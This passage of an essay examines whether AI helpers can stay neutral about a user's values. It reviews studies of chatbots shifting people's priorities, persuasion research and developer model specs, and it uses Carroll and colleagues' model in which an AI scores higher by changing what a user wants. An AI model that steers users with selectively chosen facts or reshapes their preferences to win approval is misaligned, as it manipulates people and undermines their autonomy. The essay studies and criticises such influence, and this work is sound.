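The definition isn't neutral. A girl who keeps her faith because her parents do, and who thinks religion is a private matter, fails at least two of its tests. The method therefore favours people who value independence and openness over people who value tradition. The critic John Stewart also argued in 1975 that making children state their values in front of classmates pushed them towards whatever the class found acceptable.

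Other critics, including the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, thought the method taught children that no value is better than any other. In one dialogue in *Values and Teaching*, a pupil asks if the class can decide for themselves whether to be honest on tests. The teacher replies that they can decide whether to value honesty, but must be honest on the tests. The rule is sensible, but it shows that the teacher couldn't run a classroom without relying on some values. In 1988 Harmin conceded that he and his colleagues should have put more emphasis on helping pupils adopt society's moral values as well as clarify their own.

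Alan Lockwood reviewed the research in 1978 and found little good evidence that the exercises changed pupils' values or how they felt about themselves. James Leming's later reviews were also mostly negative. These results are disappointing for the method, but they don't show that it was biased. On the discovery view, a neutral exercise should make pupils clearer about their values without changing them.

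Mara's helper can avoid some of these problems. It can refuse to choose between her job and her father for her without being neutral about everything else. If she plans to tell her father that the company is forcing her to move, the helper can say that this would be a lie.

### Three chatbots with neutral instructions

Rahman and colleagues' experiment, published in September 2026, is the most direct evidence on whether an AI system told to be neutral has a neutral effect. In each of three rounds, its 200 participants read a stranger's dilemma, wrote the stranger advice and rated how closely they themselves resembled the people in 19 short descriptions. One dilemma was about a young man who does most of the caring for a younger sibling and has just agreed to rent a flat two hours away.

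Participants had help from AI only in the second round. Three groups of 50 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a fourth group read a fixed text that combined what the three models had written about the dilemma. Each chatbot was instructed to be a "thinking partner" and not to make recommendations. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, so that the chatbot couldn't begin by agreeing with the participant.

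The researchers then calculated how much weight people gave to personal values compared with social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Each term is a person's average rating for that group of values, and the 4 and 3 are the numbers of descriptions in the first two groups. A score of zero means equal weight on the personal and social sides. All four groups of participants began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had crossed to the personal side.

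Compared with the readers, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). Someone who rated each of the three self-enhancement descriptions (success, wealth and power) one point higher and changed nothing else would show a rise of 0.43. If scores are normally distributed, shifts of these sizes would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 69th percentile. People mostly gave more importance to their own success and didn't report caring much less about others.

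By the third round, when nobody had AI, the differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. The researchers compare this to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass needle, which suits the discovery view because the needle then returns to where it pointed before. But a person may make her choice while the AI is still influencing her.

It isn't clear why the shift happened. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the priorities of wealthy Western societies, where people tend to put more weight on autonomy and achievement. But people who talked with a chatbot spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the readers did, and the extra thinking may have had some effect by itself. A chatbot could also bring up considerations that weren't in the dilemma, while the fixed text added none. A comparison group that spent the same time thinking alone or talking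 with a person would help separate these explanations.

The researchers didn't score which option people's advice favoured, so we don't know whether the shift affected it. In their advice, people reused more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but their advice didn't become detectably more alike. Someone who looked only for people repeating the same opinions would therefore have missed the shift.

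Participants couldn't have protected themselves by noticing which conversations felt biased. They rated all three chatbots favourably, and their ratings didn't predict how much their values changed.

The researchers had participants advise strangers so that everyone would face the same dilemmas. Mara's feeling for her father might make her harder to influence than the participants were. But she would probably talk longer and come back the next day, so the effect could be larger or last longer.

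### An unequal case for each side

A helper could try to be fair by making the best case for each option in turn. The voice study by Frantzi and colleagues, which had 616 participants, shows a problem with this. One group discussed feminism with a chatbot that had no assigned position. In two other groups, the chatbot was told to maintain, if it could, either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, but it was not told to persuade anyone.

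| Position the chatbot was given | Change in opinion, compared with people who only recorded their views | Chatbot introduced new evidence | Chatbot engaged with the person's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% of conversations | 74% |
| "Not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| "Too far" | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

The instructions for the two assigned positions were equivalent, but one position moved people about two and a half times as far as the other. When the chatbot defended "too far", it hedged and changed the subject more often. It engaged with the reasons of 92% of people who already agreed with that position, but only 25% of those who disagreed. People still found the chatbots about equally persuasive.

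GPT-4o has since been retired, and the study covered only one topic. One side may also have fewer good arguments, in which case an honest helper shouldn't make both sound equally strong. But if an AI system makes a fluent case for Mara's career and a vague one for her father, she could easily conclude that she has weaker reasons to stay.

The most worrying result for anyone who relies on neutral instructions came from the group whose chatbot had no position. That group's opinions moved as far in one direction as the "too far" chatbot moved opinions in the other. Some of the shift could have come from having any conversation at all, since the comparison group talked alone.

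### The values in a model's answers

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations from February 2025 in which its answers involved judgment as well as facts. Another Claude model labelled the values in each answer, and human reviewers agreed with almost all the labels in a sample. The model found at least one value in Claude's answers in 98.6% of the conversations.

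The researchers counted anything that seemed to guide an answer beyond the facts as a value, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, and few people would object to a thorough answer. But the less common values varied with the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice. If Claude asked Mara how she could keep healthy boundaries with her father, it would be suggesting that she might be too close to him.

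Huang and colleagues also give the example of someone who complains that their job doesn't suit them. An AI might suggest reshaping the role, which reflects a concern for personal agency, or treating the mismatch as a chance to learn new skills, which reflects professional growth. Both suggestions are reasonable, but another helper might ask whether work needs to be fulfilling at all.

AI systems can also change the values expressed in what people have already written. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026) recruited 465 people in India and the United States. Some of them wrote comments on hostile online discussions about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to be more constructive. Across 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments, the rewrites showed less concern for conservative values such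 as tradition and security, and more for benevolence and universalism (the welfare of others and of society).

Sometimes GPT-4 reversed the writer's position. One comment opposed same-sex marriage because it would affect India's heritage and culture, and GPT-4's version said that same-sex marriage wouldn't necessarily affect them. When other people read both versions of the comments, those who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam found the originals closer to their own values, while supporters preferred GPT-4's versions.

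Something similar could happen to Mara, though the hostile threads were an extreme case and a request to be constructive may invite some softening. Suppose she writes that in her family the eldest daughter looks after her parents. If an AI summarises this as "You want to support your father's wellbeing", it has replaced a tradition with a wish to be kind. She may not mind, or even notice, but hiring a carer would break the tradition even though it might be kind.

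GPT-4's changes favoured concern for others, whereas people in Rahman's experiment moved towards valuing their own success. The direction seems to depend on the model and the task, so a developer who corrected one bias could easily miss another.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Both companies want people to make their own decisions, but they approach this differently.

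In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models also need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation.

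Those two aims can conflict if a model thinks it understands someone's values better than she does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should consider how she might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and can raise these with her. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

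Under this rule, the model resembles Railton's fully informed advisor, except that it may use its picture of a better-informed Mara only to choose what to bring up. It could tell her to ask her father how he feels about weekday visits, but it couldn't book a removal van for her. The rule works fairly well on either view of her values.

In one of OpenAI's examples, which leans towards the discovery view, a user may come to see that the harder choice better serves their "deeper commitments". If a model suggested to Mara that staying would do this, it would be assuming that she has a deeper commitment and that it is to her father. OpenAI has also added guidance on using past conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. On the discovery view, more evidence should help, but if Mara is still deciding, a remark she made months earlier could be held against her.

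Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January. One of its lead authors is the same Joe Carlsmith who doubts that an ideal self can tell people what to value. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's choices, including ones it wouldn't make, and take their priorities seriously even when they are unusual. When reasonable people disagree because their values differ, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion, much as a judge or civil servant would. A blog post, *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, observes that beyond a few absolute prohibitions the document mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, partly so that people across the political spectrum can trust Claude.

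Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. It is easier to check in a transcript whether a model followed a rule against deciding what Mara really wants than whether it used good judgment. A model with good judgment might do better in cases no rule covers, but its own values can also influence that judgment.

Neither approach is neutral about autonomy. Both companies assume that the decision is Mara's, as most of their customers probably do. But some families would expect her to decide with her father and siblings, and a helper who kept saying "It's up to you" would be taking a side.

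Withholding a verdict may also be easier in politics than in private life, where people often ask for one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a recent week, about 0.5% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, but only about 0.01% included a request to be told whom or what to vote for. More often, people asked questions that could help them make up their own minds, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. A model that refuses to endorse anyone can still affect these people by what it includes in its answers.

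Policies like these are statements of intent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it, and notes that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. To find out whether a model is neutral, someone has to test how it affects its users.

### Whether near neutrality is good enough

The best argument for trying to be neutral is that trying makes a difference even when it fails. GPT-4o moved opinions towards "not far enough" much less when it had no position than when the researchers told it to hold that view. In Rahman's experiment, the shift was gone within one task. We still use referees even though some of them slightly favour the home team, and AI systems are easier to study than referees. Researchers can run thousands of conversations, change what comes first and see whether the answers change.

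The two views imply different uses for the results. If people already have priorities, developers should try to eliminate the disturbance. If they don't, there may be no undisturbed answer to aim for, but developers can still look for unequal treatment. They could take conversations like Mara's, swap which option would advance her career and which would keep her near her father, and check whether the model asks as many follow-up questions about each kind of reason as before.

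The objection is that the word "neutral" may make people less wary. Mara would probably discount the opinion of an uncle who has always wanted her to stay, but she has less reason to discount a system that says it has no opinion. People in both experiments also couldn't easily tell how much the conversation had affected them.

Small effects can also add up when one system talks to many people. Suppose a million people face a choice like Mara's, and the weights they would otherwise settle on are normally distributed around the tipping point with a standard deviation of 0.10. Half of them would move. If one AI system raises every weight by 0.02, about 79,000 more will move. If they talked instead to human counsellors, half of whom raised the weights by 0.02 and half of whom lowered them by the same amount, individuals would still be affected, but the total number who moved would hardly change.

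The critics are right to object to the word "neutral." A helper can avoid recommending anything and treat the options in similar ways, but no one has yet shown that an AI system can hold a conversation like Mara's without affecting what she thinks matters. It would be more accurate for the helper to say, "I won't recommend either choice, but what I ask may influence you."

Mara can also wait a while after the conversation before replying to the employer. If she already had a priority, a temporary shift like the one in Rahman's experiment should fade, leaving her original priority in place. If she didn't, she has no earlier priority to return to, but waiting gives her a chance to decide without the helper present.

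## When help becomes steering

The chatbots in the thinking-partner experiment shifted people's priorities without being asked to. Companies and political campaigns can also instruct an AI system to change people's minds, and researchers have tested how well that works. Their results give a rough idea of how far a helper could move Mara if it tried. But even a helper that isn't trying will probably influence her somewhat, so she also needs a standard for telling help from steering.

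### Chatbots told to change moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the rating, and another four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

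Among people who had both high and low ratings, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.49 to 7.10 after the conversation and to 6.97 two weeks later. The low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the acts they discussed with the other chatbot stayed at about 5.4 throughout.

Some of this may be *regression to the mean*, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so some of a person's high ratings will be higher than they would usually give. Those will tend to come down next time whether or not anyone argues, and unusually low ratings will tend to go up. The change would also last, because the first rating was the unusual one, so the two-week follow-up doesn't rule this out.

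Regression to the mean could explain much of these shifts. As a rough calculation, suppose that ratings average 6 overall and that a person's ratings of the same act on two occasions correlate at 0.7. Without any conversation, we would expect high ratings to fall from 7.49 to about 7.04 and low ones to rise from 3.19 to about 4.03. That would account for all of the immediate shift towards leniency and about two thirds of the shift towards strictness. The steady control ratings do little to rule this out, because the main comparison combines high and low ratings, and their average is near the middle, where we would expect little regression. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded regression to the mean. The most convincing check would be to show that high and low control ratings, taken separately, stayed the same.

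A second experiment, reported in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots they had built. One reasoned from moral rules, and the other was utilitarian, meaning that it favoured whatever would produce the most well-being overall. Everyone judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, then again a week later after discussing each one with their chatbot, and then alone again two weeks after that. From the pattern of answers, the researchers separately estimated how strongly each person was drawn to rules and to consequences.

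The two groups started with almost equal scores. Right after the conversations, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than those who had talked with the utilitarian chatbot, who scored 0.98 higher on consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved apart. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we don't know how much people would have changed just by thinking about the dilemmas again.

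Each chatbot strengthened one inclination without detectably weakening the other. A helper could do something similar to Mara by making her father matter more to her without making her job matter less. Her priority would have changed, though she might not feel she had given anything up.

These effects lasted much longer than the brief shift in the thinking-partner experiment. The chatbots here were arguing for a position. People also judged the same acts or dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their earlier conclusions. But if the result of Lyu and colleagues' second experiment is right, memory can't fully explain the effects, because the change carried over to people's opinions about social and political policies.

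### Policy opinions and values

Most research on AI persuasion is about politics, and the effects it finds are probably larger than Mara needs to worry about. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

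The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

To change people's views on a subject, though, an AI first has to get them talking about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy,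 because a chatbot can't force anyone into a conversation like that. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) likewise contrasts the strong results in studies with the lack of evidence that AI is persuading people in the real world.

This is less reassuring for Mara. She raised the question herself and wants to talk about it for an hour, so her conversation is more like the open one than like eight weeks of passing remarks.

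However, an opinion about a policy differs from a value because it depends partly on what someone thinks the policy would do. If an AI convinces a woman who cares about poor tenants that rent control reduces the supply of flats, she may turn against rent control and still care about poor tenants as much as before. A large shift in policy opinions may therefore involve little or no change in values. Mara already knows most of the facts about her choice, so an AI whose strength is supplying information has less to tell her. Lyu and colleagues' experiment is closer to her case, since a dilemma fixes the facts and leaves people to decide what matters more. But people change their minds more easily about an imaginary stranger than about their own father.

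It may also be easier for an AI to weaken Mara's commitments than to strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that people became less confident in their political views when an AI argued against those views in conversation, but no more confident when it argued for them. The loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days. If values work the same way, it is riskier to tell Mara that she may not have settled her priority.

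### Keeping to the truth

Suppose the employer in the other city gives every candidate a chatbot to "help you think about the move", and has instructed it to get them to accept. The chatbot truthfully tells Mara about the direct train home, the company's help with rent, and two employees who moved away from sick parents and are glad they did. It asks what she would like to have achieved by the time she is sixty, but never asks about her father. By the end of the evening she says that her career matters more to her, and she takes the job.

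In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbot gave Mara true statements that she could check, so at first sight it persuaded rather than manipulated her.

Requiring an AI to be accurate rules out some of its worst influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also found the AI more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it far less effective at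 promoting conspiracies.

Requiring accuracy works well there because a conspiracy theory is false, so someone arguing for it honestly soon has little left to say. But the employer's chatbot can say many true things in favour of moving, and they mislead Mara only if she takes them for a fair sample. A stricter version of the standard would require the helper not to leave her with a false impression.

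On the discovery view, a helper can give Mara a false impression of herself. If she had put her father first for years and the chatbot led her to think otherwise, it has failed, even if every sentence it wrote was true. On the construction view, once a helper has corrected her false beliefs about trains and salaries, the need to be accurate may not limit which priority it leads her to.

The chatbot could also admit what it is for. The evidence on whether this would protect her is mixed:

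- *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Disclosing that it was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive.
- *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, though the results don't exclude a modest one. The only version that did clearly worse was an AI that had to argue without evidence.

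Perhaps people discount an argument less when its facts would convince them no matter who stated them. If so, telling Mara about the chatbot's purpose should make her more wary of the question about being sixty than of the train timetable, which is roughly what we would want. But knowing the purpose wouldn't give her the questions about her father that the chatbot never asked.

### Asking her afterwards

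A natural test is to ask Mara a year later whether she is glad. In 2008 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for *nudges*, which steer people by changing how their options are presented without removing any. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A canteen that puts fruit at eye level passes the test if the people who eat more fruit are pleased about it.

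The test works best when people already had a clear preference and the nudge helped them act on it. Sunstein himself has pointed out that it works less well when they had none. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes him on people for whom "what they like is a product of the nudge". These people may be grateful afterwards, but they might have been just as grateful for the opposite nudge.

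Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test is indeterminate for experiences that transform people's lives, because someone might be happy with either choice. Suppose Mara moves, grows into the job and says a year later that she is glad. The employer's chatbot passes the test. Now suppose her sister had given her a chatbot instructed to keep her at home, and Mara had stayed, grown closer to her father and been glad of that. The sister's chatbot would pass too, so Mara can't use the test to decide which chatbot to listen to, or whether to listen to either.

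In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) treats the problem as more serious than a tie, because the test often seems to give the wrong answer. The influence may have produced the values that lead the person to approve of it. His alternative builds on an account of big decisions that combines the values a person has at different times instead of relying on the last set. Mara's values this evening would then count, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

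The first example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI system could exploit the test. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

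Later *rejection* is more informative than later approval. If Mara has had a year to grow into the job and still feels that the chatbot talked her into moving, that counts heavily against the chatbot. Her approval would mean more if she gave it after learning what the chatbot's instructions were and hearing the best case for staying, though the move may still have shaped her judgment.

### When the helper can change the goal

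Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. In the usual model of an AI system making decisions, the system acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed *reward function* scores the result. The system looks for the actions that give the highest total score. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function can change too. They write it as *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for everything about the person that affects how they judge outcomes, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can alter both the world and θ, so the system can raise its score either by doing what the person wants or by changing what the person wants.

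In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's judgment at the time, three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores zero. The AI therefore scores higher by converting him, although he would have objected at the start. No course of action is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the converted one, so someone has to choose whose standards should count.

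Always siding with the original person doesn't make the choice easy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was miserable. Such an AI could also hold people to opinions they would have had good reason to outgrow.

The earlier calculation shows what two of these rules would mean for Mara. In that calculation, *w* was the weight she put on her career, and she could endorse any weight from 0.35 to 0.60. If nobody helps her, the employer hires someone else and she stays.

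| What happens | Score if *w* = 0.35 | Score if *w* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| The helper does nothing and Mara stays | 5.95 | 5.20 |
| The helper leads her to move | 5.10 | 6.60 |
| The helper finds a job near home that scores 7 for career and closeness | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Suppose the job near home isn't available, and the helper's rule is to satisfy the values Mara ends up with. Leaving her career weight at 0.35 and letting her stay scores 5.95. Raising it to 0.60 and getting her to move scores 6.60, so the rule favours changing her. If the helper could change her without limit, it would do best by making her care only about her career, because moving would then score 9. Carroll and colleagues call this rule "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots resembles it, since people rate answers after reading them, when flattery or a confident tone may already have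 swayed them.

They compare eight rules in all. Some of the others base the AI's actions on what the person would have wanted if the AI had never existed, forbid it to change her preferences, or let it look only one step ahead. Another treats one version of the person as the right judge, which is how an AI would use someone's idealised values. Each rule either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI so cautious that it is hardly useful.

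The most cautious allows the AI to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the AI had done nothing. In symbols, the expected score of a plan π must satisfy

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(do nothing) for every reachable θ.

Among the plans that pass, the AI should choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this rule ParetoUD.

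The job near home passes, because 7 is higher than both 5.95 and 5.20. Leading Mara to move fails, because the Mara who puts 0.35 on her career would score it below staying. The employer's chatbot therefore breaks the rule, but so would an excellent helper who went through everything fairly with her and left her wanting to move. Doing nothing always passes, because a plan only has to be at least as good as doing nothing. The more the possible versions of someone disagree, the fewer other plans can pass, and people ask for this kind of help when those versions do disagree.

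Doing nothing isn't neutral for Mara either, since it means staying. If she would get the job unless she turned it down, the same rule would protect moving. So although the rule seems to give every possible Mara a veto, it favors whatever happens if she does nothing.

Carroll and colleagues don't think the mathematics can determine which influence is acceptable. They point out that the numbers in the example about Bob could also fit a story in which the change seemed desirable. We might approve, for instance, if the AI introduced him to something he came to love with good reason. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which influence is acceptable.

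### Limits on how far a helper may change someone

Kanwal and Tran build on this model but think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and try to limit it. An AI should promote a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* It shouldn't set someone's immediate wants, goals and deeper values against each other. If Mara wants the higher salary mainly to pay for her father's care, the helper should ask whether he needs the money or her company.
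- *Reflective endorsement.* She shouldn't reject what happened when she looks back on it.
- *Bounded influence.* The AI shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. This covers facts only, and not moral disagreements.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain it is what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. It could suggest that she ask for a three-month trial and let her flat instead of selling it.

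Reflective endorsement has the flaw that Paul and Sunstein describe, because the AI has already influenced the person looking back. The flaw matters less here because an AI that changed Mara drastically to win her approval would break the limit on influence, so the constraints are more convincing together than any one alone.

Bounded influence matters most here, and it is the hardest to apply. It caps how far a person's preferences with the AI can differ from those she would have under some *baseline*, both at each moment and in total. Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline depends on the setting. It might be hardly any intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. The choice of baseline could change how we judge the employer's chatbot, which might look harmless compared with a persuasive recruiter but alarming compared with a quiet evening alone.

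A cap can also fail to protect someone who is torn. In the earlier calculation, moving became the better choice once Mara's weight on her career passed about 0.444. Suppose she would have reached 0.43 by herself, the cap allows a shift of 0.05, and the chatbot leaves her at 0.46. The shift of 0.03 is well within the cap, but she moves to another city because of it. Under a stricter cap, the chatbot would change fewer people's choices, but those nearest the tipping point would still be at risk.

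If Mara's values are only partly settled, she would have narrowed them down somehow even without help. Applying the cap then means comparing how she settles them with help to how she would have settled them by herself, and nobody can observe the latter.

Kanwal and Tran leave open the caps, the baseline and how to measure preferences, and say that each involves a choice about values. They also admit that comparing an AI's effects with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. Their constraints are most useful as a checklist. The employer's chatbot does badly on at least one of them, because it hurries Mara towards a large commitment while she is unsure what she wants.

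### Who controls the change

Bob's story suggests looking at how the change came about. Nora Ammann does this in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which argues that people's values really can change and that only some changes are legitimate. AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes without preventing legitimate ones.

Ammann borrows the idea of legitimacy from politics. We can call an election legitimate without liking the winner, and in the same way a change of values can be legitimate whether or not the new values are good. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz:

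- Daniel, much like Callard's struggling concertgoer, suspects that he is missing something and keeps listening until he loves it.
- Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed.

All three end up with the same new value. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed down, stopped or gone another way at any point. Elsa largely lost that power. Finley's case is somewhere between the two. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but a company chose them, partly for its own profit, and Finley may have found it hard to stop.

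Mara's evening with the employer's chatbot is most like Finley's few weeks. She could have closed the window, and she could have brought up her father herself. But the chatbot chose the direction and gave her no reason to think there was another. A better helper would ask her where to begin, tell her what they hadn't discussed yet, and make it easy to go back. If she said, "I think I've been talking myself into this," it would follow up on that instead of reassuring her.

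This standard suits the construction view better than accuracy does, because it doesn't depend on there being a fact about what Mara valued beforehand. It is useful on the discovery view too, because if Mara can change the course of the conversation, she can correct a helper who has misread her.

It may be too strict about commitments. Some changes are more dangerous to abandon halfway than to finish. Mara might decide to give two years to her father and ask the helper to hold her to it when she wavers. She would have less power to change course, but she would have given up that power freely and for a reason. Ammann takes this objection seriously, and accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some changes that people would have welcomed. For Mara, a commitment with an end date and a way out in an emergency would avoid most of the conflict.

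Hidden influence is a harder problem because Mara can't redirect a conversation if she doesn't notice where it is going. In several experiments, people couldn't tell how much a chatbot had affected them. That Mara feels in control is therefore weak evidence that she is, and someone else has to check how the helper affects people.

### Comparing an AI with people who deliberate together

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a check of this kind for political opinions. The check is whether an AI changes people's minds the way a fair process does, and it doesn't specify which opinions the AI should lead them towards.

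The process they chose is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups to discuss the issues and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they ask for everyone's opinions again. By then people have heard from the other side and had time to think, and they may have changed their minds in either direction.

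Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, on subjects such as taxes, clean energy and how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss a set of these proposals with one of six AI models or, as a control, to chat with one about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This didn't happen in the control group, so the shift seems to have come from discussing the issues.

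The conversations didn't bring people closer together, though. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the AI conversations it was practically unchanged, at +0.03. The spread of opinions shrank in the polls but grew by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, although this growth wasn't clearly larger than in the control group. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that the models may have been sycophantic. A Republican in a deliberative poll has to listen to Democrats, but an AI may help each person defend what they already thought.

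It is encouraging when an AI's results resemble those of the polls, but an AI could reach similar results in a worse way. Its results could also differ from a poll's because it told people something important that the briefing materials left out. For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They also note that experts have to choose what goes into the briefings, that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that all their data are from the United States.

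Researchers could adapt deliberative polling to study choices like Mara's, though the average result wouldn't tell her whether to put her father before her job. They could recruit several hundred people facing a similar choice and have some of them spend a day with people who had moved and people who had stayed, including some who regretted moving and some who regretted staying. The others would talk to an AI. Both groups would say before and after how much weight they gave to work and to family.

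The people in such a study wouldn't need to end up closer together. Political groups that have to share a country may benefit from narrowing their differences, but there is nothing wrong with one daughter moving and another staying. It would be more worrying if people who leaned slightly towards work or family came away leaning strongly the same way, and this didn't happen in the group that met other people. That would suggest that the AI was repeating people's first answers back to them. The employer's chatbot would instead shift people towards work from all sorts of starting positions. Mara couldn't see that shift from her own conversation, however carefully she reviewed it.

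## How existing systems are built and which design choices separate them

Anyone who builds a system to help someone like Mara has to decide what it will ask first, whether it will tell her its conclusions about her, and what it will remember. The best choices may depend on whether she already has a priority. Most existing systems that deal with people's values do a different job, such as predicting a treatment or teaching a software agent to behave well, but their designers faced the same choices. Some of the designs fit the discovery view better, and others fit the construction view.

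### Predicting what a patient would want

The most ambitious proposal for discovering people's values is for those who can no longer answer questions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. In many countries, the family has to judge what she would decide if she could, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls the "counterfactual question". When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives guess the patient's choice only slightly better than chance.

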